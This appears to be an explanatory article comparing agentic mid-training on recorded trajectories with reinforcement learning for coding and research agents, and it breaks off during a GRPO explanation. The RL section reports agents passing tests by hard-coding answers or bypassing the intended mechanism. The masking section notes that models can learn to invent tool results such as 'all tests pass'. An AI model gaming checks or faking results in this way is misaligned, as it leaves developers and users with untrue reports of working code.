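# Training on Agent Trajectories in Mid-Training Compared with Reinforcement Learning

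## How language-model agents are trained

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. It becomes an agent when developers connect it to tools and run it in a loop. The model writes a request, such as to search a folder or run a program, other software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes its next step. Models learn to do this mainly by imitating recordings of agents at work or through reinforcement learning (RL), in which they attempt tasks in a live environment and receive a reward when an attempt succeeds.

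Most published work on training agents concerns the last phase of training, especially RL, but developers have begun to put recordings of agents at work into an earlier and larger phase called mid-training, as Wolfe notes in *Agentic RL*. Training on recordings requires a capable agent to copy, while RL requires thousands of working environments in which a model can try and fail. Most of the controlled evidence comparing the two comes from open models with 4 to 120 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), trained for coding and tool use. The largest commercial models may behave differently.

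### A bug fix as a trajectory

Suppose a user complains that a booking program refuses 29 February as a date. An agent's attempt to fix the bug might run like this:

| Step | The model writes | The environment returns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search the repository for "parse_date" | Two matches, one of them in dates.py |
| 2 | Open dates.py | The contents of the file |
| 3 | Edit the file so that February has 29 days | Confirmation of the edit |
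| 4 | Run the tests | One failure: the program now accepts 29 February 2023 |
| 5 | Edit the file so that February has 29 days only in leap years | Confirmation of the edit |
| 6 | Run the tests | All tests pass |

The harness is the software that connects the model to its tools. It supplies the instructions and the list of tools, runs each tool call and decides when to stop. Wolfe explains that Alibaba's Qwen3 models write each tool call between two special markers. Generation stops at the closing marker, and the harness runs the call and inserts the result into the text between another pair of markers. The model therefore receives the whole exchange as one sequence of tokens, only some of which it wrote.

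The notation in *daVinci-Dev* (2026), a study of mid-training for software engineering, fits the example well:

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(a \mid h_{t-1}, q) \qquad\qquad o_t \sim \mathrm{Obs}(a_t, \mathcal{R})$$

Here $q$ is the user's complaint and $\mathcal{R}$ the repository. The history $h_{t-1}$ holds every earlier action and tool response in order. The model, $\pi_\theta$, has parameters $\theta$ and assigns a probability to each possible next action; the action $a_t$ is a sample from those probabilities. The tool response $o_t$ comes from the environment. A trajectory is the full record,

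$$\tau = (q, \mathcal{R}, (a_1, o_1), \dots, (a_T, o_T), y)$$

where $y$ is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. Su, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *ACC*, divide the model's part further, into the reasoning it writes before acting and the action itself.

Actions also change the environment. Steps 4 and 6 run the same command but get opposite results because step 5 changed the file. Wolfe therefore counts both the condition of the environment and the text in the model's context as part of the agent's state.

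### From web text to live practice

Training usually starts with pre-training, in which the model predicts the next token across trillions of tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and scientific writing. *GLM-5* (Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, 2026) used 27 trillion tokens. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, 2026) used 15.1 trillion for its largest model, and *ZGCM-1* (2026), a much smaller model with 7 billion parameters, used 4.2 trillion.

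Very little of this text resembles the table above. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026), which presents a recipe from the chip company NVIDIA, identifies two gaps in pre-training. The sequences are typically 4,000 to 8,000 tokens long, too short for a whole repository or a long trajectory, and the corpora contain almost no agent interactions. A pre-trained model has probably read many correct leap-year functions but has rarely seen anyone search for one, get it wrong and read the failing test.

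Mid-training still trains the model to predict the next token, but changes the data and the sequence length. *TrajLong* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used about 40 billion tokens for this stage, *daVinci-Dev* used 73 billion, and Singhal and colleagues used up to 500 billion. *K2-Horizon* used about 1.9 trillion and extended the context window from 32,000 tokens to 512,000 during this stage.

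Recorded trajectories are a minority of the data even in agentic mid-training. The NVIDIA blend is 10% trajectories, 41% issues and pull requests (proposed code changes with their discussion), 20% whole repositories and 20% repeated pre-training data, with change histories, logs and long documents making up the rest. Agentic data is a smaller share in *ZGCM-1*, rising from 1.5% to 3.3% as the sequences lengthen. The *daVinci-Dev* team had 3.1 billion tokens of real agent runs but reconstructed most of its corpus from pull requests. Gains reported from agentic mid-training may therefore come only partly from recorded trajectories, and the better experiments measure the effect of the trajectories separately.

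Developers generate the recordings by running an existing model in an environment, and each attempt is called a rollout. *daVinci-Dev* ran GLM-4.6, a strong open model, up to four times on each task and kept about 18,500 attempts that passed the tests and 55,500 that did not. GLM-4.6 was the teacher, and older Qwen2.5 models were trained to imitate it. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes the same process on more than a million executable tasks. Singhal and colleagues at NVIDIA reserved their best trajectories for the next stage and used the rest, including the output of older teachers, for mid-training.

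The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates a smaller set of selected demonstrations. *daVinci-Dev* used only the passing trajectories, which total 0.7 billion tokens, and went through them five times. Developers also change the data mix during SFT. In *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026), agentic data makes up 5.7% of the tokens that the model learns to predict in the first part of SFT and 68.9% in the last.

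The distinction between mid-training and SFT is less clear than their names suggest. The largest *K2-Horizon* model used 330 billion tokens for SFT, more than four times as many as *daVinci-Dev* used for all of its mid-training. Purpose distinguishes the stages better than size does, since mid-training aims to teach broad knowledge and SFT particular behaviour. They often also differ in which tokens the model has to predict.

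Finally, in RL, the model makes its own attempts instead of learning from ones that developers supply. A program scores the attempts, and the training algorithm raises the probability of the actions in the better ones. One example is DeepSWE-Preview, a coding agent that the Agentica team and Together AI trained from Qwen3-32B with RL alone. According to Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025), the training set held 4,500 real software tasks. In each round, the model made eight attempts at each of 64 tasks. Each of the 512 attempts ran in its own container, an isolated copy of a computer system, so that it could not disturb the others. An attempt earned 1 if the resulting code passed a selection of the project's tests within five minutes and 0 otherwise.

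Three recent pipelines show how the amounts compare:

| Stage | *GLM-5* (744B parameters) | *K2-Horizon* (375B) | *ZGCM-1* (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 27T tokens | 15.1T tokens | 4.2T tokens |
| Mid-training | 1.55T tokens | about 1.9T tokens | 0.6T tokens |
| SFT | Chat, reasoning, coding and agent data | 330B tokens | 19.5B tokens, ten passes |
| RL | Reasoning, then agent tasks (over 10,000 software environments, plus terminal and search tasks), then general | Separate models for five domains, merged into one | Mathematics, code and general tasks; 384 to 3,072 attempts per step |

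This order is a convention, and some developers depart from it. For its largest model, the *K2-Horizon* team ran RL directly after mid-training, merged the five resulting models, and finished with SFT, partly because the merged model performed poorly with unfamiliar harness formats. The *ZGCM-1* team left agent tasks out of RL and reports scores from the model after SFT. That model therefore learned to search the web by imitation, whereas DeepSWE-Preview was trained from a general-purpose model into a coding agent without an intermediate stage of imitating recorded bug fixes.

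### The imitation loss, and what masking removes

Mid-training and SFT both work by next-token prediction, and Peng and colleagues write the objective in a form that covers both. Let $x_1, \dots, x_L$ be the tokens of a trajectory and let $m_i$ be 1 if the model must learn to predict token $i$ and 0 if not. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\sum_i m_i} \sum_i m_i \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

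Each term is small when the model gave the recorded token a high probability. A token that the model gave a 50% probability adds about 0.69 to the sum, and one it gave 1% adds about 4.6. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the average, so the model learns to write what the teacher wrote in the same position.

Loss masking sets some of the $m_i$ to 0. For agents, usually only the model's own reasoning, tool calls and final answer count toward the loss. In the bug fix, this keeps the middle column of the table and masks the user's complaint, the system's instructions and the right-hand column. But the masked tokens remain in the model's input. When the model is trained to produce the second edit at step 5, its input includes the failure message from step 4, but the loss does not penalize it for failing to predict that message.

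Without masking, the model would also be trained to predict tool responses. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, warns that this teaches a model to hallucinate them. In the example, such an agent could write "all tests pass" itself instead of running the tests. The guide also notes that most tokens in agent trajectories come from the environment, so masking removes most of the record from the loss.

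Masking tool responses, which means leaving them out of the loss, is standard practice in SFT, but developers disagree about whether to do it in mid-training. *daVinci-Dev* and *ZGCM-1* both trained on every token during mid-training and switched to masking for SFT. Singhal and colleagues mid-trained the same 30-billion-parameter model twice on 100 billion tokens, with and without masking, and then applied identical SFT. The masked version solved 37.8% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding test, and the unmasked version solved 27.5%. They ran each version only once, on one model, but the 10.3-point gap is far larger than the one or two points that the NVIDIA researchers attribute to chance.

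Masking also has drawbacks. Peng and colleagues point out that the computer still has to process the masked tokens, so much of the computation produces no direct training signal. Su and colleagues add that the signal reaching a tool response comes mainly from the action immediately after it. A model can learn to choose a sensible next step and still be poor at combining facts it read twenty steps apart.

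Developers can also mask some of the model's own steps. *GLM-5* keeps erroneous steps in the input but excludes them from the loss, and *Nanbeige4.2-3B* does the same with turns judged unreliable. In the bug-fix example, developers would mask the careless edit at step 3 and train on the correction at step 5, so the model would be trained to recover from the mistake but not to make it.

### Whose history the model learns from

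The imitation loss always asks the same thing: given this history, what did the teacher do next? The history is part of the recording. If the student had been at the keyboard, it might have opened a different file at step 2, and every later line of the table would have been different. Writing $h$ for a history and $a$ for the action that followed it, the two training objectives are

$$\text{imitation: } \max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(h,a) \sim \text{teacher}} \left[ \log \pi_\theta(a \mid h) \right] \qquad \text{RL: } \max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta} \left[ R(\tau) \right]$$

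where $R(\tau)$ is the reward for a whole trajectory. The difference on which the rest of the comparison turns sits in the subscripts. In imitation someone else produced the history. In RL the model produced it, and as the model changes during training, the histories change with it. Researchers call data from the model in training on-policy and data from anyone else off-policy.

Masking and knowledge of the outcome are less useful for telling the routes apart, because both routes can use them. Together AI also excluded tool responses from the loss in RL. A developer who keeps only recordings that passed their tests has used a reward to choose the data, although the teacher still produced the histories in those recordings.

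Which mistakes appear in training depends on whether the trajectories come from a recording or from the student itself. Suppose the student tends to edit the configuration file first, and the recording doesn't show what happens after that edit. Imitation then cannot teach the student how to recover, and one unfamiliar step can lead to another. In RL, the student would make the bad edit and receive the actual error. However, RL with a reward of 0 or 1 has nothing to reinforce if the student never fixes the bug, while a recording already contains a working fix.

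### How researchers score agents

The basic score is pass@1, the share of tasks an agent solves in one attempt. Researchers usually average it over several runs because the model's output varies. Pass@k is the share of tasks the agent solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If attempts at a task are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^k$.

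Together AI reports that DeepSWE-Preview scored 42.2% at pass@1 and 71.0% at pass@16 on SWE-bench Verified. If every task had been equally hard for the model, a 42.2% success rate per attempt would have given a pass@16 above 99.9%. The tasks therefore varied widely in difficulty. The model solved some reliably and others occasionally, and it failed all sixteen attempts on 29% of them. Pass@16 counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds, so achieving 71.0% in practice would require recognising the successful attempt. When automatic methods chose among sixteen attempts, the score was 59%. Singhal and colleagues report pass@k alongside pass@1 because a high pass@k can indicate that RL could improve the model by making its occasional successes regular.

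Five benchmarks recur in the research:

- SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects, and the project's own tests decide whether the agent's change works.
- Terminal-Bench sets hard, realistic tasks that an agent must complete through a computer's command line.
- BFCL, the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, checks whether a model picks the right function and fills in its arguments correctly.
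- tau2-Bench puts the agent in a customer-service conversation with a simulated user, where the agent has to follow company policy and both sides can operate tools.
- MCP-Universe tests agents on tasks with real external services, such as maps and code hosting, which they reach through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools.

Scores from different papers are hard to compare because the harness affects them so much. Singhal and colleagues found that one of NVIDIA's models, without mid-training, solved 59.7% of SWE-bench Verified in the OpenHands harness and 42.1% in Codex. Comparisons within a single study that holds the harness and later training fixed are much more reliable. The field's best systems have also improved quickly. In the agentic test scores that *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) tracks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 49% in October 2024,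 and Claude Opus 5 reached 97% less than two years later. Most controlled training experiments use considerably weaker models than these.

The name DeepSWE can refer to a model or a benchmark. The model is DeepSWE-Preview, the RL-trained model from July 2025, which its developers often shorten to DeepSWE. The benchmark, which Huang, Lee and colleagues published in 2026, has long software tasks written from scratch and is much harder than SWE-bench Verified. After mid-training and full SFT, the larger NVIDIA model solved 74.3% of SWE-bench Verified and 15.7% of DeepSWE.

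## The case for training on trajectories before post-training

Supporters of agentic mid-training think that SFT and RL come too late, and with too little data, to teach a model to act. They argue that post-training a general-purpose model has to teach new skills and good behaviour at the same time. They also argue that SFT and RL cover a narrow range of tasks, because developers can get only a small share of the world's software projects to run automatically. Mid-training, they say, can use the failed, messy and outdated trajectories that SFT discards, and performance keeps rising as developers add more tokens.

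Almost all the experiments behind these claims compare models trained with and without the extra stage. They give good evidence that agentic mid-training helps, but they rarely test whether putting the same effort into more SFT or RL would have helped more.

### Teaching skills and behaviour together

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made the argument about skills and behaviour in their paper on AgentFounder, Alibaba's model for "deep research", meaning questions that take many web searches to answer. An agent doing this research has so many possible moves at every step that developers cannot collect enough good trajectories to cover them. Over a long search, it is also often unclear what the correct behaviour would have been. SFT and RL therefore reinforce a few specific patterns, which the model learns to reproduce instead of learning to choose. Su and colleagues trace the problem to the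 use of a general-purpose model that has no built-in leaning towards agent behaviour. Post-training must then teach the model the abilities it needs and match them to expert demonstrations at the same time, and they think these goals conflict.

Su and colleagues support the diagnosis with scores on BrowseComp, a test of finding hard-to-find facts on the web. OpenAI's Deep Research scored 51.5%, against 30.0% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 26.4% for GLM-4.5, two leading open models of the time. But the gap could have many causes, and GLM-4.5 doesn't fit the diagnosis well because, as they mention in a footnote, its developers had already put synthetic agent trajectories into mid-training.

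### How AgentFounder produces actions without running tools

Search engines and page readers charge for each call, so collecting hundreds of billions of tokens of real research trajectories is very expensive. The AgentFounder team avoided these fees by having language models write actions that are never executed.

The process starts from web pages, Wikipedia, old search results and discarded trajectories. A model rewrites these as short factual statements and files each under the entity it concerns. Another step combines several statements from one file into a question. In the paper's example, the file on Paris holds visitor numbers for the Louvre, a bedbug scare in 2023 and the aircraft orders at the 2025 air show. The resulting question, whose answer is Riyadh Air, is which buyer at the show placed exactly as many firm orders as options. It does not name the city, the museum or the show.

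The team then generated two kinds of training text from such questions, under the name first-order action synthesis:

- For planning, a model analyses the question and writes only the first tool call. The team stopped there because it had found a strong correlation between the quality of the first step and eventual success. The facts behind the question are on file, so a second model can judge whether the proposed search would probably find them. About half of the raw examples were sound. The filter removed 43.5% of them and raised the sound share to 82%.
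- For reasoning, a model splits the question into parts and answers them from memory. It then receives the relevant facts, corrects its answer and writes out the final reasoning. The team kept the text only if the final answer was right.

Higher-order action synthesis starts from a real trajectory instead. At each step, a model writes several alternatives to the agent's action, and the program shuffles them together with the original. The text then gives the agent's choice and the actual tool response. In the leap-year bug fix, the options might be opening dates.py, opening the configuration file and running the tests. The agent chose dates.py, so the text continues with that file's contents. A trajectory with $K$ steps and $N$ alternatives per step yields $(N+1) \times K$ candidate actions. The text ends with a verdict of correct or incorrect.

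This turns one path into many visible decisions, but it shows results only for the chosen options, and a rejected alternative might have worked better. In a failed trajectory, the original action still appears as the choice at every step, and only the final verdict shows that something went wrong.

Training began from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, an open model with 30 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active for each token. The first stage used about 200 billion tokens, mostly first-order data and short higher-order examples, in sequences of up to 32,000 tokens. The second stage used another 100 billion tokens of selected higher-order data, in sequences of up to 128,000 tokens. Post-training consisted of SFT alone.

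To measure the effect of the stage, the team applied three different SFT sets to the original model and to the mid-trained one. Each cell below gives the pass@1 score without the stage and then with it, in percent:

| SFT set | BrowseComp, English | BrowseComp, Chinese | GAIA | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 26.9 → 31.4 | 29.8 → 35.6 | 67.0 → 72.8 | 23.5 → 30.4 |
| B | 28.6 → 39.9 | 35.6 → 43.3 | 71.8 → 72.8 | 27.0 → 31.5 |
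| C | 24.5 → 38.8 | 36.7 → 44.3 | 68.9 → 71.8 | 27.9 → 28.9 |

All twelve scores rose, by an average of about six points for each SFT set. Some gains were tiny. With set B, the one-point gain on GAIA, a test for general assistants, amounts to a single question, because the version used had 103 questions. The large gains were on BrowseComp, which mainly requires the model to keep searching. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, depends more on what the model can do with the facts once it has them, and Su and colleagues suggest that this is why their data raised its scores less.

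The consistent gains across three SFT sets are good evidence that agentic mid-training helps, but weaker evidence for the original diagnosis. With set B and no agentic mid-training, the general-purpose model already scored 28.6% on English BrowseComp, close to the 30.0% of the far larger DeepSeek-V3.1. Post-training a general model evidently worked quite well, and mid-training made it work better. DeepSWE-Preview, which learned to fix bugs through RL alone, is another example of post-training succeeding without a special foundation.

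Su and colleagues also looked directly for the supposed conflict between learning skills and learning behaviour by comparing losses during SFT. After 1,340 identical steps, the original model had a loss of 0.866 and the mid-trained one 0.795. This means the original model gave the typical recorded token a probability of about 42%, compared with 45% for the mid-trained one. But any model already trained on similar text would start SFT with an advantage, so the lower loss does not show that the two kinds of learning conflict.

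The larger gap in the evidence is that the AgentFounder paper has no control for the amount of training. The comparison model saw about 300 billion fewer tokens, and no version was trained on that many extra tokens of ordinary text, SFT or RL instead. A fair defense is that nobody has 300 billion tokens of good demonstrations for SFT, and this shortage is part of the paper's argument.

Figures from Singhal and colleagues at NVIDIA allow a rough version of the comparison at a smaller scale. They applied either 33 billion or 100 billion tokens of SFT to the same 30-billion-parameter model, with and without 100 billion tokens of mid-training:

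| Training | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual |
|---|---|---|
| Short SFT | 57.1% | 48.6% |
| Long SFT | 59.7% | 55.9% |
| Mid-training, then short SFT | 57.9% | 56.8% |
| Mid-training, then long SFT | 63.5% | 59.6% |

An extra 67 billion tokens of SFT raised scores on SWE-bench Verified more than 100 billion tokens of mid-training did, and raised scores on the multilingual version nearly as much. So mid-training was not clearly the better use of tokens at first. However, SFT was close to its ceiling at 100 billion tokens, and mid-training still added 3.8 and 3.7 points on the two benchmarks. This suggests a more modest case for mid-training, which is that it is useful once more SFT would add little. Neither study includes an equivalent comparison with RL.

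### The shortage of software that runs

To let an agent practise on a software project, developers need a container with the right version of every dependency and tests that actually check whether the agent completed the task. *Youtu-LLM* (2025), Tencent's report on a model with 2 billion parameters, describes building these as a significant bottleneck. Automated set-up fails often enough that people have to verify the results. The Tencent team worked around this by adding tasks that a program can check without running the project, such as finding the faulty file or renaming a function everywhere it appears. These tasks are easier than fixing real bugs, but they let the team use many repositories that an RL developer would have to skip.

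Runnable tasks have become much less scarce since then. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes 76,000 of them, which a joint Alibaba team built for its ROME model by drawing on more than 20,000 repositories. *IQuest-Q1* (October 2026) reports building more than a million. Text is still more plentiful, since NVIDIA collected 12.1 million merged pull requests for its recipe, but a million executable tasks would be enough for a long RL run. The count overstates the variety, because many tasks can come from one repository. *IQuest-Q1* describes suitable trajectories as scarce and concentrated in a limited set of tasks and environments, and its team used ordinary pre-training documents as seeds for tasks on other subjects.

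The shortage of environments is also a weaker argument for training on recorded trajectories than its proponents suggest. The IQuest team needed its environments in order to record trajectories, because a teacher needs a working environment as much as an RL student does. If environments are the bottleneck, the argument favours data that requires no execution, such as pull requests, static tasks or AgentFounder's unexecuted actions. It gives no reason to prefer recorded rollouts over RL, except that a recording remains usable after the environment has shut down.

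*No Second Run* (November 2026) aims to put hundreds of billions of tokens of agent trajectories into pre-training itself, and it faces the same obstacle. In the paper's view, the main difficulty is turning varied, real development work into tasks that run and that a program can verify, and only extensive use of agents can do this at the required scale. If anything, moving trajectories earlier in training has made executable tasks more valuable.

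### Failed and leftover trajectories

SFT and RL both produce far more trajectories than they use. Su and colleagues point out that developers usually grade the whole attempt, so a mistake near the end can cause dozens of sensible steps to be discarded. Grading each step separately would preserve those steps, but nobody can do so reliably, and training directly on unreliable grades can make a model collapse. Mid-training can use these discarded trajectories without assigning a reward to each step.

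AgentFounder does this through higher-order synthesis. *Youtu-LLM* describes two other methods. For coding, the Tencent team identified edits and tests as the actions that mostly decide whether an attempt succeeds. In successful trajectories, it wrote alternatives at every edit and test. It cut off each failed trajectory just before the first edit or test and wrote one new action there. If the leap-year agent had never fixed the bug, this method would keep the search and the opening of dates.py, then add a new attempt at the edit. For web research, the team kept failed trajectories whole and added an analysis of the steps that explains why the answer is wrong.

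ROME's developers used trajectories in a separate stage of mid-training. The model has 30 billion parameters and is from the same Qwen3 family as AgentFounder. The first stage used roughly 500 billion tokens, mainly exercises in separate software skills. These were naming the files to change in response to a user's complaint, writing the edit, writing a test for a finished fix, and revising code after a reviewer's comment. The team built these exercises from issues and pull requests and had larger models add the reasoning. A smaller portion was general text covering mathematics, logic puzzles and descriptions of tool use.

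The second stage used about 300 billion tokens of trajectories in which strong teacher models, including Claude and a Qwen3 coding model with 480 billion parameters, worked in sandboxes such as file systems and simulated shops. The team included failures that were followed by a correction, so that the model could learn how to recover. In SFT, by contrast, the team removed from the loss every turn that caused a tool or execution error.

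*Let It Flow* describes 30 billion tokens of trajectory records, but the second stage used ten times that amount. The team must have repeated the records about ten times or used other data that the paper does not describe.

ROME solved 57.4% of SWE-bench Verified, against 46.3% for Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct, a coding model of the same size. ROME's training also included a million-example SFT set and a new RL algorithm, and the published scores do not separate their effects from those of mid-training.

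AgentFounder is the only one of these three projects that tested reuse directly. It trained one model on 50 billion tokens of first-order data, which consists of questions, plans and reasoning produced without live tools. It trained another on 50 billion tokens that mixed first-order data with higher-order data, which reuses real trajectories. Both models then received the same SFT. The model trained on the mixture scored the same on English BrowseComp, 3.1 points higher on the Chinese version and 2.9 points lower on GAIA. On average, reusing trajectories in this way made almost no difference to single-attempt scores, and nearly all of the improvement over the original model came from the first-order data. The sequence length used in this test cut off some of the higher-order examples, which may have hidden part of their value.

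The economic argument for training on leftover trajectories is reasonable, since developers have already paid for them. It is still unclear whether failed trajectories teach a model something that an equal amount of other agent data would not.

### Do the returns keep growing?

Su and colleagues trained versions of AgentFounder on up to 315 billion tokens of agentic mid-training data. Average pass@3 rose from 54.2% with none of this data to 62.2% with all of it. The first 15 billion tokens added 3.8 of those 8 points, and the remaining 300 billion added 4.2, or about one point for every doubling of the data. They describe this as a logarithmic law.

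The team introduced the longer 128,000-token sequences at the 65-billion and 315-billion marks, and 2.8 of the 8 points gained came at those two steps, so part of the apparent benefit of more tokens came from longer sequences. The single-attempt scores also look flatter than the curve. With SFT set A, a model with only 50 billion tokens of two-stage mid-training scored 35.5% on English BrowseComp, 37.2% on Chinese BrowseComp and 72.8% on GAIA. The finished model in the table above, with about six times as many tokens, scored 31.4%, 35.6% and 72.8% after the same SFT. Random variation could explain the small decline, but none of the three scores improved with the additional 250 billion tokens.

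Tencent's curve has a similar shape. *Youtu-LLM* devotes its last stage before SFT to agentic data, with trajectories making up about 60% of a 340-billion-token budget. The team had about 200 billion tokens of them:

| Trajectory type | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Code | 70B |
| Deep research | 60B |
| Reasoning rewritten as analysis, plan, action, reflection and summary | 25B |
| Tool use and planning | 25B |
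| Mathematics | 20B |

Scores on APTBench rose by more than 6 points over the stage, with a large part of the gain in the first 34 billion tokens. The paper gives that as roughly 20% of the total, but it is 10% of the stated budget, so the early gain was steeper and the later returns slower than the paper's percentage implies. Tencent designed APTBench to test agent skills in models before post-training, using mostly multiple-choice and completion questions. The answers to its planning questions come from successful trajectories, so the benchmark rewards a model for resembling the kind of data this stage supplies.

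Results for the finished agents matter more, and most of them also favour agentic mid-training. After the same post-training, the model with agentic mid-training solved 17.7% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 12.4% for the model without it, and 33.4% compared with 26.2% at pass@8. Agentic mid-training also raised scores by 2.8 points on GAIA and 2.5 on tau2-Bench, but lowered them by 1.3 on the function-calling test BFCL. Post-training included RL on mathematics, programming problems and instructions, but not on agent tasks.

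The model without the stage again got no other training in its place, so it missed 340 billion tokens, some of them ordinary text. It also appears to have missed the final reduction of the learning rate (the size of each update), which the team lowered from $4 \times 10^{-5}$ to $10^{-7}$ during the same stage. Such a reduction usually improves a model regardless of the data. The 5.3-point gain on SWE-bench Verified is probably real, but agent trajectories may not account for all of it.

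Further gains also seem to require new data rather than repeated data. The Tencent team repeated its mathematical trajectories up to five times. Results improved up to three repetitions, but at five the model became worse at calculating and checking solutions. Training on the tool-use trajectories for more than one pass damaged coding and tool use. If ROME's second stage did repeat its trajectories ten times, it used far more repetitions than the number that hurt the smaller model.

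In NVIDIA's much longer run, the benefit of adding more data depended heavily on the test. Scores on SWE-bench Verified were up 3.4 points after 100 billion tokens of its mixed data and 3.8 points after 500 billion. On the multilingual version of the benchmark, the gains were 1.6 and 7.0 points. Developers have more reason to expect continued returns when the extra data covers something new, such as other programming languages.

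### Which developers have adopted the stage

By late 2026, agentic mid-training was common among developers who publish their methods. *Work Agents* (2026), an October survey of agents for professional work, identifies it in DeepSeek-V4 and Step 3.5 Flash. Singhal and colleagues summarise the recipes of GLM-5 and Qwen3-Coder-Next, and NVIDIA used the stage in a released model, according to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026). The published details vary a lot:

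| Model | What its mid-training included |
|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 160B tokens built from about 10 million pairs of issues and pull requests |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | Trillions of tokens in sequences of up to 256,000, with 600B of repository data in 370 programming languages |
| Step 3.5 Flash | Software and tool-use data at 32,000 tokens, then agent data, synthetic reasoning and long documents at 128,000 |
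| DeepSeek-V4 | Agentic coding data |
| IQuest-Q1 | Trajectories, natural text and question-answer pairs, at up to 512,000 tokens |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | 65.4B tokens of repositories, issues, pull requests, commit histories, logs and trajectories |

Such wide adoption suggests that developers find the stage worthwhile in their own tests. It provides little evidence about mid-training as an alternative to RL, because these developers generally use both. Singhal and colleagues also complain that developers seldom explain in their technical reports how they chose and weighted the data or what each choice contributed.

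NVIDIA is an exception. It compared Nemotron 3.5 Super with and without the stage under the same experimental SFT. With the stage, the model solved 10.4% of tasks on the difficult DeepSWE benchmark, up from 6.4%, and scored 61.8% on SWE-bench Verified in the Codex harness, up from 48.4%. But the stage damaged the model's handling of very long inputs. Its score on RULER-1M, a test with million-token inputs, was 33.5 afterwards, and NVIDIA needed another 9 billion tokens of training to raise it to 81.0. The company left the stage out of the smaller Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, even though its researchers had found clear gains on that model.

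## The case for teaching agent behaviour by reinforcement learning

The case for RL is that a model learns agent behaviour best from its own attempts. It practises in the situations its own choices lead to, including its bad choices. The reward depends on whether the task was completed, so an attempt can earn full reward even if it looks nothing like a teacher's. Because the model isn't trained to imitate a teacher, it may end up better than any teacher available.

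### The argument from experience

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) is the best-known general statement of this view. Silver and Sutton accept that imitating people gives a model broad competence. But they think that human data good enough to improve a strong model is running out, and that new theorems and inventions are by definition missing from it. They argue that further progress needs data that improves as the agent does, and they predict that "any static procedure for synthetically generating data will quickly become outstripped".

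Recorded trajectories are static because they come from a teacher with a fixed level of ability. The imitation loss is lowest when the student's choices match the teacher's, so further training on the recordings would pull a better student back towards the teacher's level.

Silver and Sutton give the example of AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes formal mathematical proofs. It began with about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians. Its RL algorithm then generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs, and AlphaProof became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This is good evidence that experience can take a system well past its human examples. Conditions were unusually favourable, though, because a proof checker takes little compute to run and doesn't accept wrong proofs. AlphaProof also started from human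 proofs, so it is an example of a little imitation followed by much more RL.

The teacher limits the student less than the argument implies. Suppose a teacher fixes a certain bug in one attempt out of four, and developers keep only the attempts that passed. A student trained to copy those attempts could fix the bug more reliably than the teacher does. Developers can also make new recordings whenever a better teacher appears, but they cannot record a solution to a task that no teacher ever solves.

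Judging outcomes is difficult too, because an agent can pass a test for the wrong reason. In the leap-year example, it might write code that recognises the exact dates in the tests. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a coding agent from the Chinese company Kuaishou, reports that some passing trajectories rely on hard-coded answers or bypass the intended mechanism, while some failed ones contain useful searching and repair. Carelessly built environments may never run the intended tests. Developers who select recordings by test results have the same problem, but they can inspect a recording before training on it, whereas in RL the model keeps producing new attempts and any shortcut that earns a reward becomes more common.

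Sutton has since extended the argument to synthetic data, which he calls "a big mistake" in Sequoia Capital's interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. Khurram Javed, co-founder of their company, Oak Lab, says that people have to decide which synthetic data is worth generating, so human expertise remains the bottleneck. When the interviewer objects that self-driving companies have trained successfully in simulation, Javed asks how many engineers it took to build and repair the simulator.

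That answer also counts against most current agent RL. Engineers choose the software projects, build the containers and decide which tests count, and the model stops learning when training ends, which Sutton regards as a basic flaw. The argument from experience therefore supports RL over training on recordings, but Sutton and Javed want an agent that never stops learning, and neither method produces one. Sutton also says that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends" and sees no conflict in principle between them.

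### How multi-turn GRPO works

The survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes ordinary language-model RL as a single step, in which the model gives one response and receives a score. An agent instead takes many steps and sees only part of its environment at a time. Developers can reward the agent for finishing the task, for progress along the way, or for both.

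Much of the open research uses some version of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that DeepSeek introduced for mathematical reasoning. Here is how the multi-turn version would train a model on the leap-year bug:

1. The model attempts the same task 16 times, each time in a fresh copy of the repository. It chooses tokens partly at random, so the attempts differ.
2. A program runs the tests. Suppose four attempts pass and earn 1, and the other twelve earn 0.
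3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward, 0.25, from each score. The passing attempts get +0.75 and the failing ones −0.25. These numbers are called advantages.
4. The algorithm raises the probability of the tokens that the model wrote in the passing attempts and lowers the probability of those it wrote in the failing ones. It masks the tool responses, which the model didn't write.

The group mean estimates how well the model normally does on the task. Older methods such as PPO usually train a second network to make this estimate. GRPO's main attraction is that it gets the estimate from the other attempts instead.

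The original version also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With $R_i$ for the reward of attempt $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ for the mean and standard deviation, the advantage and the quantity to maximise are

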